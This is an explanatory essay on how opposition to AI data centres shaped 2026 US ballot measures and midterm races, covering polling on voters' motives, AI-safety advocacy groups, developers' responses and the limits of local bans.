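Some other trackers include slightly different measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), for example, cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. Opponents of data centres lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

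Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. In Trenton, Barry Blankenship began leading an opposition group after developers proposed two projects near his home. The city voted 80% in favour of banning data centres above 25 MW, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. One of the strictest measures passed in Kansas. For ten years, it bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons (380,000 litres) of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

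A ballot measure can win by a large majority and still not be binding. Mother Jones reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, backed restrictions on data centres, but every Illinois measure in Ballotpedia's count was advisory.

Data centres also affected the races for office, though how much is unclear. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, which gives the widely quoted 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* says "over half", but this figure may come from the same survey, because American networks have traditionally shared an exit poll.

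Voters could name several major factors, however, and about nine in ten named corruption and the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue still mattered because it added to anger about prices. But it also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because many Republicans had turned against data centres too.

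Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long periods of Republican control in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They might have won anyway, since President Trump and his party were unpopular for many reasons. The local measures are better evidence of what people think of data centres, because voters were deciding only that issue. Most towns that held a vote already had strong opposition, but national surveys also show opposition. In the NBC exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

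### What people object to

The best evidence on motives comes from a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026, which its authors describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. It found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, respondents gave these reasons:

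| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Quality of life, including noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The low figure for bills is surprising, because WVXU heard about them constantly in Ohio and Reason calls electricity prices the main concern. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. Asking about a data centre in the respondent's own community brings to mind local harms such as noise, but even a data centre a hundred miles away can raise that person's electricity bill. The categories also overlap. One answer the researchers give as an example of concern about quality of life also mentions "energy issues".

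Land and jobs do not appear as separate categories. Several ballot measures dealt with the conversion of farmland or open land, so land matters in some places. Critics also say that data centres employ too few people to justify their tax breaks, and some voters fear that the AI they run will take their jobs.

The 13% who distrust AI do so for different reasons. One wanted AI "proven safe" before companies use it on a massive scale, while others distrusted the industry. The share who oppose data centres because they fear losing control of advanced AI is therefore probably well below 13%. A person's view of AI may still influence how they see a local project. CBS found that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters oppose having a data centre nearby. Voters who think AI will help society are more open to one. The poll cannot show which opinion came first, and a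 resident angry about a noisy data centre might come to dislike AI as a result.

### Groups that oppose advanced AI

PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. ControlAI, which supported the proposed British kill switch, lobbies for stricter AI laws. Neither group's case depends on objections to data centres' noise or water use.

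They seem to have had little to do with the local campaigns. According to Data Center Watch, the state and national organisations joining residents' groups have mostly focused on energy, water, land use and electricity costs. Groups that spoke about the November results included Black Voters Matter, whose organisers heard about data centres while canvassing in Florida, and the League of Conservation Voters. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, came closer to making the connection, telling Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for both rising energy prices and voters' fear "about being replaced by AI".

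Some politicians have combined opposition to data centres with calls to restrict AI development. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, has been outspoken about data centres and wants to ban superintelligence. His plan builds on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

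An alliance could bring PauseAI many more supporters, much as the students and scientists from Freiburg strengthened the protest at Wyhl. But the two sides want different things. Residents of Trenton might be satisfied if a developer built in another county or paid for its own power station, but PauseAI would gain nothing because the developer would still train the same model. The two sides would find it easier to agree on a national moratorium on new data centres, which would also slow the growth of AI.

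### Local benefits, private power and other places

Developers and their supporters mostly respond by citing economic benefits. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030, and lists jobs and tax revenue as further benefits. The foundation represents business, but CBS polling earlier in the year found that more Americans expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to harm it. Hopes of new jobs in a former mill town also led to Maine's veto.

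A data centre's benefits to its town don't help customers elsewhere whose utility bills have gone up. Trump has asked technology companies, governors and utilities to promise that data centres will cover their own costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect other customers from those costs. If these efforts worked, they might weaken the opposition without stopping any projects.

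Developers can also build their own power plants. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests that on-site generation may help projects address concerns about the grid and household bills. But the dispute in Memphis was partly about pollution, and neighbours who accept a data centre may still object to gas turbines.

Some developers are looking for smaller sites. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking projects of 20 to 30 MW because their largest ones face delays. Many of the new bans start at 25 MW, which is still a lot of computing. At 14.5 kW for each eight-chip server, a site just below the limit could power:

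25,000 kW ÷ 14.5 kW = about 1,700 servers

Cooling would reduce that number somewhat. A cap of 25 MW could therefore block the huge sites that developers want for training but still allow a site that serves a great many users.

Developers could also build elsewhere. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect that some projects may move to other states, and days after the election Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. But nobody seems to have published a list of where blocked projects went, so it is unclear how many moved and how many ended.

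Existing counts of blocked projects could easily mislead readers about whether local opposition reduces the country's total data centre capacity. If a developer lost a vote in Ohio and built the same data centre in Indiana, a tracker of local disputes would record a blocked project, but total capacity would be unchanged. A developer might also propose the same building in three towns while intending to build only one. Researchers would need to know who the customer was and whether it found the same capacity elsewhere, and companies often keep this secret.

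### The limits of a local veto

Local opponents have the most power before a project has its permits. A council can refuse to rezone the land, a state can withhold a permit, and voters can remove officials who ignore them. Each of these takes months or years. Once a developer has its approvals, state law often protects those approvals, according to National Law Review. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

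None of the measures that Ballotpedia describes would close a data centre already running. Blocking new ones may even help the owners of existing ones, who could charge higher rents with less competition. If a model running in an existing data centre became dangerous, a local ban on building new ones would give officials no way to stop it.

A long national halt to data centre construction would do more than the halts in individual states, which so far are temporary, incomplete or both. It could delay frontier training and leave the world with fewer machines on which a dangerous system could run. But it would require action by Congress or by most states together, and other countries could still build.

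Opponents can also indirectly affect AI systems that are already running, by electing politicians who want to regulate them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike a local building ban, such an order could apply to a model already in use.

The election made laws of this kind more likely, but not certain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and some Republicans also support AI safety rules. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Senate votes would have to include at least 11 Republicans.
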